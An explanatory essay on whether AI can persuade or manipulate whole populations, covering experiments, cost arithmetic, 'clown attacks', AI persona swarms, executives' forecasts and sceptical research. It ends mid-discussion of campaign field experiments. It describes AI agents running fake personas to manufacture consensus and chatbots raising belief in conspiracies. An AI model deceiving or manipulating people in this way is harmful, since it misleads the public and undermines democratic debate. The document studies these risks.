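# Mass persuasion and manipulation by AI: what it would cost, how well it works, and the role of social media

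## What mass persuasion means and how it is measured

Mass persuasion is the attempt to change what large numbers of people believe, feel or do by communicating with them. Advertising, election campaigns, public-health drives and state propaganda are all forms of it. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) puts advertising spending in 2021 at more than $700 billion, about 0.75% of the world's output. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a new means of persuasion. One model can hold a separate conversation with each member of an audience, and very many of these conversations at once. People disagree about whether this makes it possible to steer the opinions of a whole population or whether doing so would still take too many resources. The disagreement is partly substantive, but it also arises because the two sides define "persuade" differently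 and measure the results in different units.

### Persuasion, manipulation and mind control

Persuasion is a neutral term that applies to a fraudster as well as to a doctor who talks a patient into taking a medicine. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, contrasts it with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons and leaves the listener free to weigh them. According to the study, a manipulator exploits biases or misrepresents information so that the listener judges badly, and deception (deliberately causing a false belief) is one form of manipulation. Coercion is different because it takes options away from a person.

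Philosophers have not settled what separates manipulation from persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most of their definitions into three rough groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each has trouble with ordinary cases. If manipulation is hidden influence, for example, then nagging and guilt trips don't count, because the target notices them. Experiments on AI mostly set this question aside and record whether people changed their minds. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because it does not distinguish participants who responded to a manipulative cue from those who responded to a decent argument.

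Mind control is a much stronger notion. The kind people fear from AI would have to be reliable, so that whoever used it could choose a person and a belief or action, and make that person adopt the belief or take the action. It would not have to go as far as "global manipulation", the free will literature's term for reprogramming all or most of a person's mental states, for example by brainwashing or direct interference with the brain. Hypnosis and subliminal advertising are the popular models for such a power, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the usual accounts of their effectiveness as almost certainly wild exaggerations.

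### The strong claim and the weak claim

Claims about AI persuasion take a strong and a weak form, which need different evidence. The strong claim is that AI can reliably steer any chosen person to a chosen belief or action. The weak claim is that AI can move the average opinion of a population by a few points.

Nearly all the experimental evidence bears on the weak claim and does not support the strong one. An average shift of 10 points on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that a tenth of the people moved by 100 and the rest didn't move. The experimenter usually can't tell which happened, because no one both receives the message and goes without it.

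Even a very large effect falls far short of establishing the strong claim. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48% of the people who began by opposing a policy supported it after a text conversation with an AI. For human persuaders the figure was between 24% and 34%, depending on the group. But just over half of the AI group still did not support the policy, even though they had volunteered for a study, and the 48% includes anyone who would have changed their mind without being persuaded. A test of the strong claim would have to name the person and the belief in advance and then count the failures.

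The weak claim still matters, because a small shift can decide a close election. Suppose one candidate leads by 504,000 votes to 496,000 in an election with a million voters. Each voter who switches from the leader to the rival narrows the gap by two votes, so 4,001 switches, about 0.4% of the electorate, would reverse the result. A campaign that could produce this shift would decide the winner without controlling any particular voter, provided it knew beforehand that the race was this close and the other side did not respond with a similar campaign.

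### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers measure persuasion mainly through randomised experiments. In the policy studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, each participant first rated their agreement with a statement about British policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a control group. The control group also chatted with an AI, but about a neutral, non-political subject. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards, all participants rated their statement again.

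The control group is needed because ratings can change even without persuasion. People reconsider, click a little differently the second time, or guess what the researcher hopes to see. If the average rating rises from 50 to 60 in the persuaded group and from 50 to 52 in the control group, the persuasive effect is 8 points, because 2 of the 10 points would have occurred anyway. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the conversation. The rating taken beforehand lets researchers adjust for each person's starting point, which makes the estimate more precise.

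Researchers express the remaining noise as a confidence interval. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ordinary members of the public acting as persuaders had an effect of 4.7 points, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 6.1. If researchers repeated the same experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect. Elite debaters became 1.0 point more persuasive after the same researchers coached them, but the interval ran from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may have had no effect. The interval accounts only for chance variation, not for any differences between paid volunteers and voters.

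The choice of control group, and whether a study measured any change of mind, can change what its result means. In the DeepMind study, the control group read information cards that the researchers had picked to favour one side, just as they had told the AI to favour one side. The study's effects are therefore what a slanted conversation adds to slanted reading, which is a tougher baseline than small talk. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) criticise OpenAI's risk assessment of its o1 model for relying mainly on raters' judgments of how persuasive a text seemed, which are rarely a guide to how many minds it changes.

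### Two units that look the same

Researchers often report movement on the 0 to 100 scale in "percentage points", a term also used for changes in the share of people who hold a view. Confusing the two is probably the most common error in reading this research. The invented example below shows how much they can differ. In each row, 100 people rate a policy, and anyone who rates it above 50 counts as a supporter.

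| Group | Ratings before | Ratings after | Shift in the average | People who change sides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divided | 50 people at 20, 50 at 80 | 50 people at 25, 50 at 85 | 5 scale points | 0 |
| Opposed | 100 people at 25 | 90 people at 25, 10 at 75 | 5 scale points | 10 |
| Wavering | 100 people at 48 | 100 people at 53 | 5 scale points | 100 |

An average shift of 5 scale points can raise support for a policy by 0, 10 or 100 percentage points, depending on where people started and who moved. A 5-point effect in an attitude experiment therefore doesn't mean that 5% of the vote would change.

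Chen and colleagues reported one experiment in both units, which gives a rough idea of the exchange rate in practice. Their chatbot argued that immigrants without legal status should be eligible for the lower, in-state rate of college tuition. Straight after the conversation, an index of three related questions had moved by 0.363 on a five-point answer scale. Such a scale has four steps from end to end, so this is about 9 points when stretched to 0 to 100. The share of people supporting the tuition policy itself had risen by about 13 percentage points. Five weeks later the index effect was 0.206, or about 5 points out of 100, and the rise in supporters was also about 5 percentage points. The rate had changed within a single experiment. (The index covers two extra questions, so the match is loose. And a "supporter" here includes someone who moved from indifference to mild agreement, who may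 be some way from voting on it.)

Studies of behaviour use further units, and "percentage points" can mean different things. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg and four co-authors, 2026) found that conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. In the later experiments on charity, an AI beat professional fundraisers by 14.7 "percentage points" of a £1 bonus, meaning that the average participant gave 14.7 pence more. The share of participants who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher. A table of persuasion studies in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes both shifts in agreement with a policy and a rise in people's error rate at a task, all in percentage points. The report warns that the effects are measured in different ways, so readers can't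 rank the rows by size.

### From one conversation to a population

All these experiments begin with somebody who is already paying attention. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that people must first receive a message, which means coming across it and taking it in, before they can accept or reject it. Those who follow politics closely receive the most messages, but they are also the quickest to spot and reject one that clashes with their values. People who pay little attention are easier to convince, but they receive fewer messages.

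Chen and colleagues apply this to chatbots and point out that nearly all research on AI persuasion covers only the second step. Experimenters achieve the first step, getting people's attention, by paying participants. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, paid theirs about £12 an hour to take part in the conversation. Outside the laboratory, a campaign has to get that attention some other way.

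Zaller had a third step too. Asked for an opinion, people sample whatever considerations happen to be near the top of their minds, and average them. If that is right, a rating taken a minute after a conversation partly records what the person has just been hearing about, and some of the effect should fade as other things crowd in. Put together, the three steps suggest a simple piece of bookkeeping:

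**lasting change = people reached × effect per person × share of the effect that lasts**

If a campaign reaches 1,000,000 people, wins over 2% of them and keeps a quarter of those, it ends with 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 5,000 people. "Reached" means that a person saw or heard the message. The effect must be a share of people, because the result is a number of people, and it must be net of anyone the message puts off. It should also be the effect in ordinary life rather than in an experiment. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video advert's effect in a survey experiment would carry over to a real advert on YouTube. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

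Any figure for how much of a persuasive effect lasts should state when the effect was measured. For an election campaign, the effect that matters is the one remaining on polling day. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that between 36% and 42% of an effect remained after one month. In the 2026 experiments, about 14% remained after five to ten months.

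The terms multiply, so a tenfold gain in any of them has the same effect, but they do not vary by the same amount. Ben Tappin argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes a study that multiplied the persuasive effect of each vaccine link on Facebook by its views. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered the intention to get vaccinated more per view than unflagged sceptical links did. But the unflagged links had far more views, and lowered it by an estimated 2.28 percentage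 points per user, about 46 times the 0.05 points for flagged links.

The formula is a first approximation. It leaves out the other side's reply and people who pass the message on to friends. It also multiplies averages, which gives the wrong result if the people who are easiest to reach are unusually hard or easy to persuade. Zaller's account gives a reason to expect that they are.

### What a persuaded person costs

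The cost of persuading one person follows from the same terms. If one exposure costs *c*, then reaching *N* people costs *N* × *c*. If a share *e* of them change sides because of it, the campaign has persuaded *N* × *e* people. Divide the first by the second, and *N* drops out:

**cost per persuaded person = cost of one exposure ÷ share of exposed people who change sides**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each exposure costs 40 cents and 2% of the people exposed change sides. Each persuaded person then costs $0.40 ÷ 0.02 = $20. If only a quarter of them stay persuaded until polling day, each person who stays persuaded costs $80. The 4,001 switches in the election above would then cost about $320,000, which is not much for a campaign of that size. But the campaign would also have to reach about 800,000 of the million voters, and making the messages cheaper would not reduce that number.

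Suppose that 4 of the 40 cents pay for writing the message and 36 for delivering it. If AI made the writing free, the cost per persuaded person would fall from $20 to $18, whereas if it doubled the message's effect, the cost would fall to $10. Much of the debate over AI and mass persuasion is about which of these AI does, and how spending is actually split between writing and delivery.

A campaign needs several kinds of resources to produce these numbers. It needs computing power to run a model and perhaps to train it to persuade. Staff decide what to say, check the output and manage the operation. Data on individuals can help find people who are open to changing their minds, and may help tailor the message to them. Social media accounts or advertising space carry the message to the audience. Burtell and Woodside expect the mix to depend on the market. If companies sell persuasive AI as a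 service, a campaign might need only money, but if regulation keeps such tools off the market, they expect access to AI experts to become the scarce resource.

The audience's attention is harder to get than any of these. The essay *Risks from AI persuasion* identifies personal interaction time as the main bottleneck on existing persuasion, since friends and partners probably influence people far more than adverts do and nobody can hire enough people to fill that role. A language model removes the need for a human speaker's time, but listeners still have to give theirs. If the campaign in the invented election relied on 14-minute conversations, its 800,000 voters would have to give it about 187,000 hours in total.

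## The view that AI brings mass mind control within reach

People who expect AI to make mass mind control possible usually picture software that tests its influence on millions of people and adjusts to the results, large numbers of artificial personas, or chatbots that accompany a person for years. They rarely picture a more persuasive speech or advert.

One of the most sweeping versions of this view appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many contributors worry about the dangers of advanced AI. In *AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks* (2023), a writer using the name "trevor" argued that the means of steering human thought already exist, that big technology companies and intelligence agencies probably have them, and that people working on AI safety are a likely target.

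### From behavioural data to control

Social media companies can record what billions of people look at, how fast they scroll past each post and when they leave. Phones and laptops also have cameras, microphones and motion sensors, which trevor believes intelligence agencies can tap. A pause of a few milliseconds over a post means nothing in one person's record, but trevor argues that such pauses correlate with traits and later actions across billions of hours of behaviour, so an analyst can use the records of similar people to predict what someone will do.

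Influencing people, as opposed to predicting what they will do, requires experiments. A platform chooses what each user sees, so it can show different combinations of posts to different groups and compare what they do next. A "multi-armed bandit" algorithm automates this by trying every option a little, then moving most of its trials to the options that have worked best. Nobody needs to know why a combination works. In trevor's view, this makes academic psychology obsolete, because psychologists have to think up each hypothesis and can run only so many studies.

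Sample-size calculations partly support this. Suppose half of a platform's users take some action, and a changed feed raises that share by one percentage point. Researchers would need about 40,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and about 4 million in each for a difference of a tenth of a point. Few psychologists could run either test, but a large platform could. But an effect that takes millions of people to detect is tiny, and twenty people would be enough to detect a technique that reliably controlled them. On trevor's argument, the best use of a huge user base would be to try hundreds of thousands of techniques in the hope of finding a rare powerful one, which works only if one exists.

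The argument therefore also depends on a premise about the brain, which trevor calls "a kludge of spaghetti code" running outside the environment it evolved for. Badly organised software has "zero-days", flaws that attackers can use before the maker knows of them, and trevor expects minds to have similar flaws. The first attempt doesn't have to succeed, because the algorithm "will keep trying until it finds something that works".

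Repetition could in principle turn a weak influence into something close to control. If each independent attempt had a 1% chance of working on a given person, the chance that at least one of 300 worked would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. But the attempts are unlikely to be independent. Someone who has ignored an idea fifty times is more likely than average to ignore it again, and if only 20% of people are open to the idea, no number of attempts will persuade more than 20%.

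The hardest part is measuring success. A bandit algorithm needs a reward it can observe, and a change of belief leaves no record like the clicks and viewing times that arrive almost at once. trevor accepts that feeds can steer people only "insofar as those directions are measurable", and suggests facial expressions, heart rate and scrolling speed as substitutes, but gives no evidence that anyone has used these to measure belief. The essay quotes at length from Mark Andrejevic, a surveillance scholar who described in 2014 how interactive media had turned daily life into a laboratory. Andrejevic left open the main question of whether those who can predict what people will do can also learn to control it.

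### The clown attack

trevor's evidence that minds have exploitable flaws is the "clown attack". An attacker who wants people to avoid an idea makes sure that foolish or disreputable people are its most visible supporters. Everyone else notices who holds the idea, fears being taken for one of them, and stops thinking about it. The attacker never has to refute the idea or censor it. The essay's main case is the theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory, which in trevor's account ended up as the property of "right-wing clowns" although anyone trying to understand the pandemic needed to consider it. A platform could produce the same result by choosing which supporters of an idea its users see.

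trevor put the probability that the brain is highly vulnerable to clown attacks above 90%, and the probability that they are common and that governments or intelligence agencies use them deliberately above 70%. Both figures are personal estimates. An attacker doesn't need AI to carry out a clown attack, either. In trevor's argument, AI matters because it can discover techniques of this kind, including ones nobody has thought of.

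Status plausibly affects which ideas people will entertain, but that is little evidence of a hidden programme to exploit it. Plenty of ideas attract embarrassing supporters without anyone's help, so a successful attack would look like bad luck. According to trevor, this deniability makes the technique attractive to attackers, but it also means that the examples can't show that anyone used it. The essay's wider argument has the same problem, since trevor concedes that a world in which thought-steering technology had won five or ten years ago would look much like a world without it. The essay concludes that the burden of proof lies with those who think our minds are safe. That may be a sensible rule for choosing precautions, such as covering a webcam, but it doesn't help anyone estimate whether the technology exists.

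### The objections, and how trevor answered them

One commenter wrote that basically nothing in the essay was true and objected to its comparison between humans and software. The commenter argued that a flaw in an operating system can give an attacker total control, whereas junk food, an exploit that works on humans, might get people to eat 5% more calories a day. Another reader replied that religions, parties and national identities already have a hold on most of humanity without any secret technique, and that there are many stages between a 5% effect and total control. The reply makes a fair point about how far influence can go, but it gives less support to the idea of mind control, since a church or a party can't pick a stranger and a belief and be confident that the stranger will adopt it.

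The first commenter also doubted the motive, saying that companies work to keep people on a site and sell them things, not to steer their thoughts. trevor answered that the essay was about Facebook, Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the intelligence agencies, not companies like OpenAI, and that methods developed for profit would be put to other uses while the United States and China were competing in information warfare. trevor was again inferring this from incentives. One reader thought it about 70% likely that someone had carried out a deliberate clown attack, but saw no evidence that such attacks were widespread or that AI companies used them.

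The strongest objection came from another commenter, who argued that targeted adverts still miss constantly, although few kinds of influence attract more money and effort. YouTube's recommendations didn't even reflect the fact that this commenter wasn't a Christian. The commenter reasoned that if a company could steer people's choices, it would be selling them more. trevor replied that adverts which anticipated people's wishes had unnerved users in the mid-2010s, so platforms are now cautious and, for example, show some adverts at random. This would explain clumsy adverts whether or not platforms had better methods, and it assumes that companies competing for the same advertising money all forgo a great deal of it.

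In the same exchange, trevor agreed that the exploits in the essay were "very squishy and unreliable" compared with real zero-days, and that the term had been a mistake. trevor also withdrew the phrase "mathematically provable", explaining that it referred to statistical reasoning, not a proof.

A more sympathetic reader suggested that trevor meant a diffuse influence rather than brainwashing in the usual sense. The effect on each person would be small, but it would show up across a population and could decide the fate of a movement. trevor did not dispute this. On that reading, *AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks* argues for the weak claim in the language of the strong one. Its evidence also supports only the weak claim. The critics accepted that platforms collect vast amounts of data and optimise for engagement, and people do take cues from status. But it remains a guess that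 anyone can steer a chosen person this way, or is secretly doing so.

### Swarms and synthetic consensus

A more cautious argument starts from the same human habit of looking at who else believes something. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science* with 22 authors, warns of groups of AI agents that run social media personas. Such a swarm would maintain identities and memories over time, pursue shared goals with varied wording and tone, adapt to how people respond, need little human oversight and be able to operate on several platforms. Older botnets (networks of automated accounts) repeated similar messages on a schedule, and that similarity made them easier to detect. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) applies the idea to Africa, excluding human operators who merely use AI to manage many accounts.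 It sorts AI-enabled systems into four levels, the highest being swarms that change their own intermediate objectives and redistribute tasks during a campaign.

Schroeder and colleagues most fear "synthetic consensus". Personas that fit into different communities would express the same view in each community's own style and like the posts that support it. A member would see apparently unconnected people, some of them from the opposing political camp, arriving at the same opinion. The posts wouldn't need good arguments, because the number of voices and their apparent independence would persuade people, an effect psychologists call social proof.

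People who rely on social proof are usually being reasonable. Suppose 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will then be right about 98% of the time. If all 101 voices repeat the judgement of a single person, the majority is right only 60% of the time, and if that person is lying the voices are worth nothing. An onlooker who believes the voices are independent gives one opinion the weight of a hundred. A careful reader can find the hole in a bad argument, but the only thing wrong with a synthetic consensus is that the people in it don't exist. (The clown attack relies on a related cue. It makes an idea look shameful, where a swarm makes one look normal.)

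Experiments offer some support for the mechanism. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) put 127 British and American participants into group chats with three AI agents. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In a second, one agent opposed the participant and the other two agreed with them. The third began the same way, but the two supporters switched sides one after the other. On factual questions, unanimous opposition changed opinions fastest and most, exceeding the changes in the third condition by 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations, depending on when the researchers measured them. On questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent, which matters because much of politics is about values.

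These figures include movement away from the agents' position as well as towards it. When the agents sounded scripted or repetitive, participants often suspected coordinated pressure and held to their original view more firmly. This suggests that a crude swarm of agents could backfire, and that the fluency and variety of current models would matter more than the quality of their arguments. Every participant faced three agents, so the experiment can't show how three agents compare with one.

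People's suspicion of AI may protect them less as AI agents become more common. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups had to agree on a shared description. People were less willing to adopt wording from partners they took to be AI, but this reluctance weakened when AI agents made up a large share of the group.

The *Science* article offers more forecast than evidence about swarms in the real world. It cites deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, audio or video) in the 2024 election campaigns of Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and laboratory studies in which language models shifted deeply held beliefs. But it gives no example of an operation with all the properties of a swarm. It says that one adversary "could" or "may" run thousands of personas, test millions of small variations and gradually change a community's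 norms. It calls its routes to harm "conditional claims" that are likely to depend on whether platforms reward coordinated messaging. It also lists things that could limit the damage, such as people moving to smaller communities or relying more on verified news outlets.

Their main historical example is the 2016 Twitter campaign by Russia's Internet Research Agency. In that campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the cost and slowness of human operators, which AI could remove. But most of the content also reached few users, so faster and more varied accounts would help only if they reached people outside that 1%.

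Some of the harms in the article don't require anyone to change their mind. A swarm could harass a journalist or a politician until they withdrew from public life. It could make people so unsure who is real that they stopped taking part in public debate. It could also fill the web with text meant to end up in the training data of language models, which is apparently the purpose of the "Pravda" network, a pro-Kremlin operation that copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people read. On persuasion, the article makes the weak claim that operators nudge public discourse over time, without choosing what a particular person will think.

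### "Superhuman persuasion"

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post dated 25 October 2023 that he expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion" long before its general intelligence surpassed that of people, and that the results could be very strange. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post.

Altman's post is compatible with two meanings of "superhuman". The word can mean just better than people, and AI has already reached that level in at least one setting, since it won over more opponents than the human persuaders did in the policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. OpenAI, Altman's company, gave the word a far more demanding meaning two months after his post. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated the persuasive power of models on a four-step scale. "Medium" meant matching typical human-written content or a conversation with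 an ordinary person, and "high" meant matching a "country-wide change agent". "Critical", which OpenAI described as a "superhuman persuasive threat", meant being able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which is very nearly the strong claim.

OpenAI described its thresholds as speculative, and it dropped this one in April 2025, when it stopped specifically evaluating persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Its recent models had reached "medium" by then. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer regarded mass manipulation as a critical risk.

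Altman continued to worry, but about persuasion that nobody intends. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an interview recorded on 17 October, he imagined the whole world talking to one model that "just subtly convinces you of something". This is the weak claim with the largest possible audience, and it isn't mind control because nobody chooses the belief. His host, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he found people pretty hard to persuade, and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

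Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, comes closest to the strong claim. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he writes that much more powerful models would probably be capable of "essentially brainwashing many (most?) people into any desired ideology or attitude". He expects dictators to be the most dangerous users, but adds that AI companies could do it to their own customers. His evidence is that today's models already have a powerful psychological influence on some people, as in "AI psychosis", where a chatbot reinforces a user's delusions, and in romantic attachments to chatbots. These cases show that a chatbot can affect some people profoundly, but not that anyone can choose the result. Altman described the psychosis cases as "a very tiny thing, but not a zero thing".

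Amodei, however, describes a personal assistant that someone consults every day, that gets to know them over months or years, and that uses this knowledge to shape all their opinions. Unlike a clever message or a crowd of fake accounts, such an assistant would not have to compete for attention, because its user would already consult it daily. The policy experiments tested only conversations that lasted minutes, so their results can neither confirm his forecast nor rule it out.

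## The view that minds stay hard to change at scale

Many political scientists expect AI to have far less influence. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (Nyhan, Pan, Siegel and Velez, 2026), a chapter in an American Political Science Association volume, argues that fears about AI's effect on public opinion will probably prove exaggerated. Most people consume little political news, and Nyhan and colleagues expect this to continue however widely AI spreads. They think AI is more likely to reinforce people's existing habits than to transform them, and that lasting changes of opinion will remain hard to produce at scale.

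People who hold this view grant that AI helps groups that used to lack the staff to produce content or monitor what people say online. PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* describes a website that published far more articles after it adopted AI, but readers found the new articles only about as persuasive as the old ones.

The other exception is state control over AI development, which could build a government's preferred narratives into the technology. State media may already do this indirectly, by shaping the text that models learn from. *State media control influences large language models*, a paper from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that in an audit of 37 countries, models gave more pro-government answers in a country's own language if that country had less media freedom.

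### More supply, the same demand

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that cheaper production changes little because misinformation was already cheap to produce. Extra supply would raise consumption only if falsehoods were scarce, or if many people wanted falsehoods they couldn't find. Neither seems to be true. Misinformation is free and plentiful, yet the average internet user consumes very little of it. Most of it is consumed by a small, very active group who look for it because they distrust institutions or are strong partisans. Conspiracy theories are about equally easy to find across countries, but they are more popular in corrupt ones.

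The same paper questions whether better-made falsehoods would matter much. It estimates that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable news before misinformation gained ground, because people read so little misinformation. If 5 of every 100 articles someone reads are misleading, a 1% rise in their reading of reliable articles adds as many articles as a 19% rise in their reading of misleading ones.

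Evidence from the 2024 elections fits this account. Reason's *AI Isn't Destabilizing Elections* (2025) describes how the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan analyzed 78 pieces of AI-made political content. They found no intent to deceive in 39, and estimated that making something similar to each of the others without AI would have cost a few hundred dollars at most.

But that is the price of a single video or image, which any number of people can see, whereas a conversation has to be produced afresh for each person. AI cuts costs most for conversations, which the argument about supply barely covers. Simon, Altay and Mercier mention chatbots that befriend people and then feed them misinformation, but only in a footnote, where they set the idea aside as "entirely speculative". Their argument also covers only falsehoods, not the accurate but misleading stories that did more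 damage in the study of vaccine links on Facebook.

Of the argument's points, the one about attention carries over best to conversation. American campaigns now use AI to exchange text messages with voters, and one firm told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*) that more than 3 million texts had led to over 35,000 conversations, or roughly one for every 86 texts.

### Vigilant listeners

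Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote *Misinformation reloaded?*, doubts mass persuasion for a more general reason. He thinks people are not gullible. *Epistemic Vigilance*, which he wrote with Sperber, Clément and others, proposes that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. According to *How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017), people use these mechanisms to compare a message with what they already believe, judge whether its source is competent and well-meaning, and evaluate its arguments.

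Mercier gave an evolutionary argument for expecting such mechanisms in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Communication lasts only if both sides benefit on average. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them, and evolution would favour listeners who stopped paying attention. Chimpanzees, which have little reason to trust one another, generally ignore a person who points to show them where something is. Humans rely on communication for almost everything, so they must have some way of filtering it.

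This argument shows only that listening to others was beneficial on average in an environment without mass media, so a skilled persuader could still succeed often today. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't panic yet*, cite stronger, more direct evidence from a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) covering more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. On average, people were good at telling true news from false, and they erred more by doubting true stories than by believing false ones.

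Anyone who uses Mercier's theory to dismiss AI persuasion has to account for two-way conversation. In the interview, Mercier said that people are stubborn partly because they can't exchange arguments with those who bombard them with messages. He said that with friends and colleagues, people mostly change their minds when they should, and that strong arguments produce the most dramatic changes. A chatbot can answer objections, so the theory gives a reason to expect it to persuade people where a leaflet would fail. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon accepts that the most advanced models persuade people, but he expects little effect on elections because political views are hard to shift and messages have to compete for attention.

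Vigilance might still protect people if good arguments mostly favoured the truth. Simon and Altay point to an experiment in which a chatbot reduced belief in false conspiracy theories but not in a real conspiracy, the CIA's MK Ultra programme. But *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o could also increase belief in conspiracies. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced this effect, but a dishonest operator would not give that instruction. A corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs, so participants were still open to argument, but they had not been vigilant enough to resist the first conversation.

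*The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) suggests that the qualities that make chatbots useful may also let them get past the defences that make people hard to persuade. This is a hypothesis, but it fits Mercier's account of how people choose whom to trust. Someone who has had hundreds of sound answers about cooking and tax from an assistant has good reason to think it competent, and may then trust its answers about politics too.

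### The difficulty of finding a persuasive message

Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, approaches the question from computer science and asks how much work it takes to find a persuasive message at all. In this model, a persuader has a list of facts and wants a listener to believe some claim. Each fact rules out some of the ways the world might be. The persuader decides which facts to report, and the listener updates on those by the rules of probability. The problem is then:

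**Given a list of facts, a claim E and a threshold p, is there a selection R of the facts for which P(E | R) ≥ p?**

P(E | R) is the probability the listener gives the claim after hearing the selected facts. Selecting facts is difficult because they change one another's meaning. Hearing that a factory reported few accidents makes it seem safe, until you also hear that it stopped recording minor ones. A persuader therefore can't always score the facts one by one and keep the best, and may have to compare whole selections. Twenty facts allow about a million selections, and fifty allow more than a thousand trillion.

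Wojtowicz proves that the problem is "NP-complete". Anyone can check a proposed selection quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Wojtowicz thinks this helps explain why people accept a ready-made case they would not have assembled themselves, even when all the facts are public.

To prove that a problem is this hard, mathematicians usually show that a quick method for solving it would also solve a problem they already know to be hard. Wojtowicz uses "exact cover", which asks whether you can choose sets from a given collection that together contain every element without overlapping. The proof turns each set into a fact, so that the listener becomes certain of the claim if the chosen sets together contain every element and no element belongs to all of them. But that last condition doesn't rule out overlaps.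 The sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} satisfy it even though every pair overlaps, so the proof as written fails.

The theorem is still true, and one can prove it using a related problem called "set cover", which asks whether a limited number of the given sets can together contain every element. Suppose each fact rules out some possibilities in which the claim is false, but also one in which it is true. The persuader then has to rule out the unfavourable possibilities with few enough facts to keep enough of the favourable ones. With suitably chosen probabilities, this is the same problem as set cover, which is also NP-complete.

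A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy in most cases. Wojtowicz gives an example in which the facts are separate measurements of a quantity and the persuader wants to convince people that its average is high. The persuader only has to report the high measurements. A campaign also doesn't need the best possible message. One that moves its audience by a few points is enough for the weak claim, and the theorem doesn't imply that such messages are rare.

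A broadcast campaign also needs to search only once, because it can send a good message to millions. A conversation may need a new selection of facts for each listener, but the listener's objections help by revealing which facts matter to them. Wojtowicz uses the theorem to explain why law, advertising and politics employ so many skilled people. If that is right, machines that search with little effort would remove one reason persuasion has been expensive, which would give sceptics little reassurance.

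### What real campaigns achieve

The sceptics' best evidence comes from elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new studies. In a typical field experiment, a real campaign contacts randomly chosen voters by post, by phone, in person or through adverts, and researchers compare their choices with those of voters it did not contact.

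In the earlier experiments, contact within two months of a general election raised support for the campaign's candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that campaigns persuade about one in 800 of the voters they contact, and their most optimistic estimate is one in 175. In the invented election above, a campaign needed 4,001 voters to switch. If it contacted all one million voters, it would win over about 1,250 on the best guess and about 5,700 on the optimistic one.

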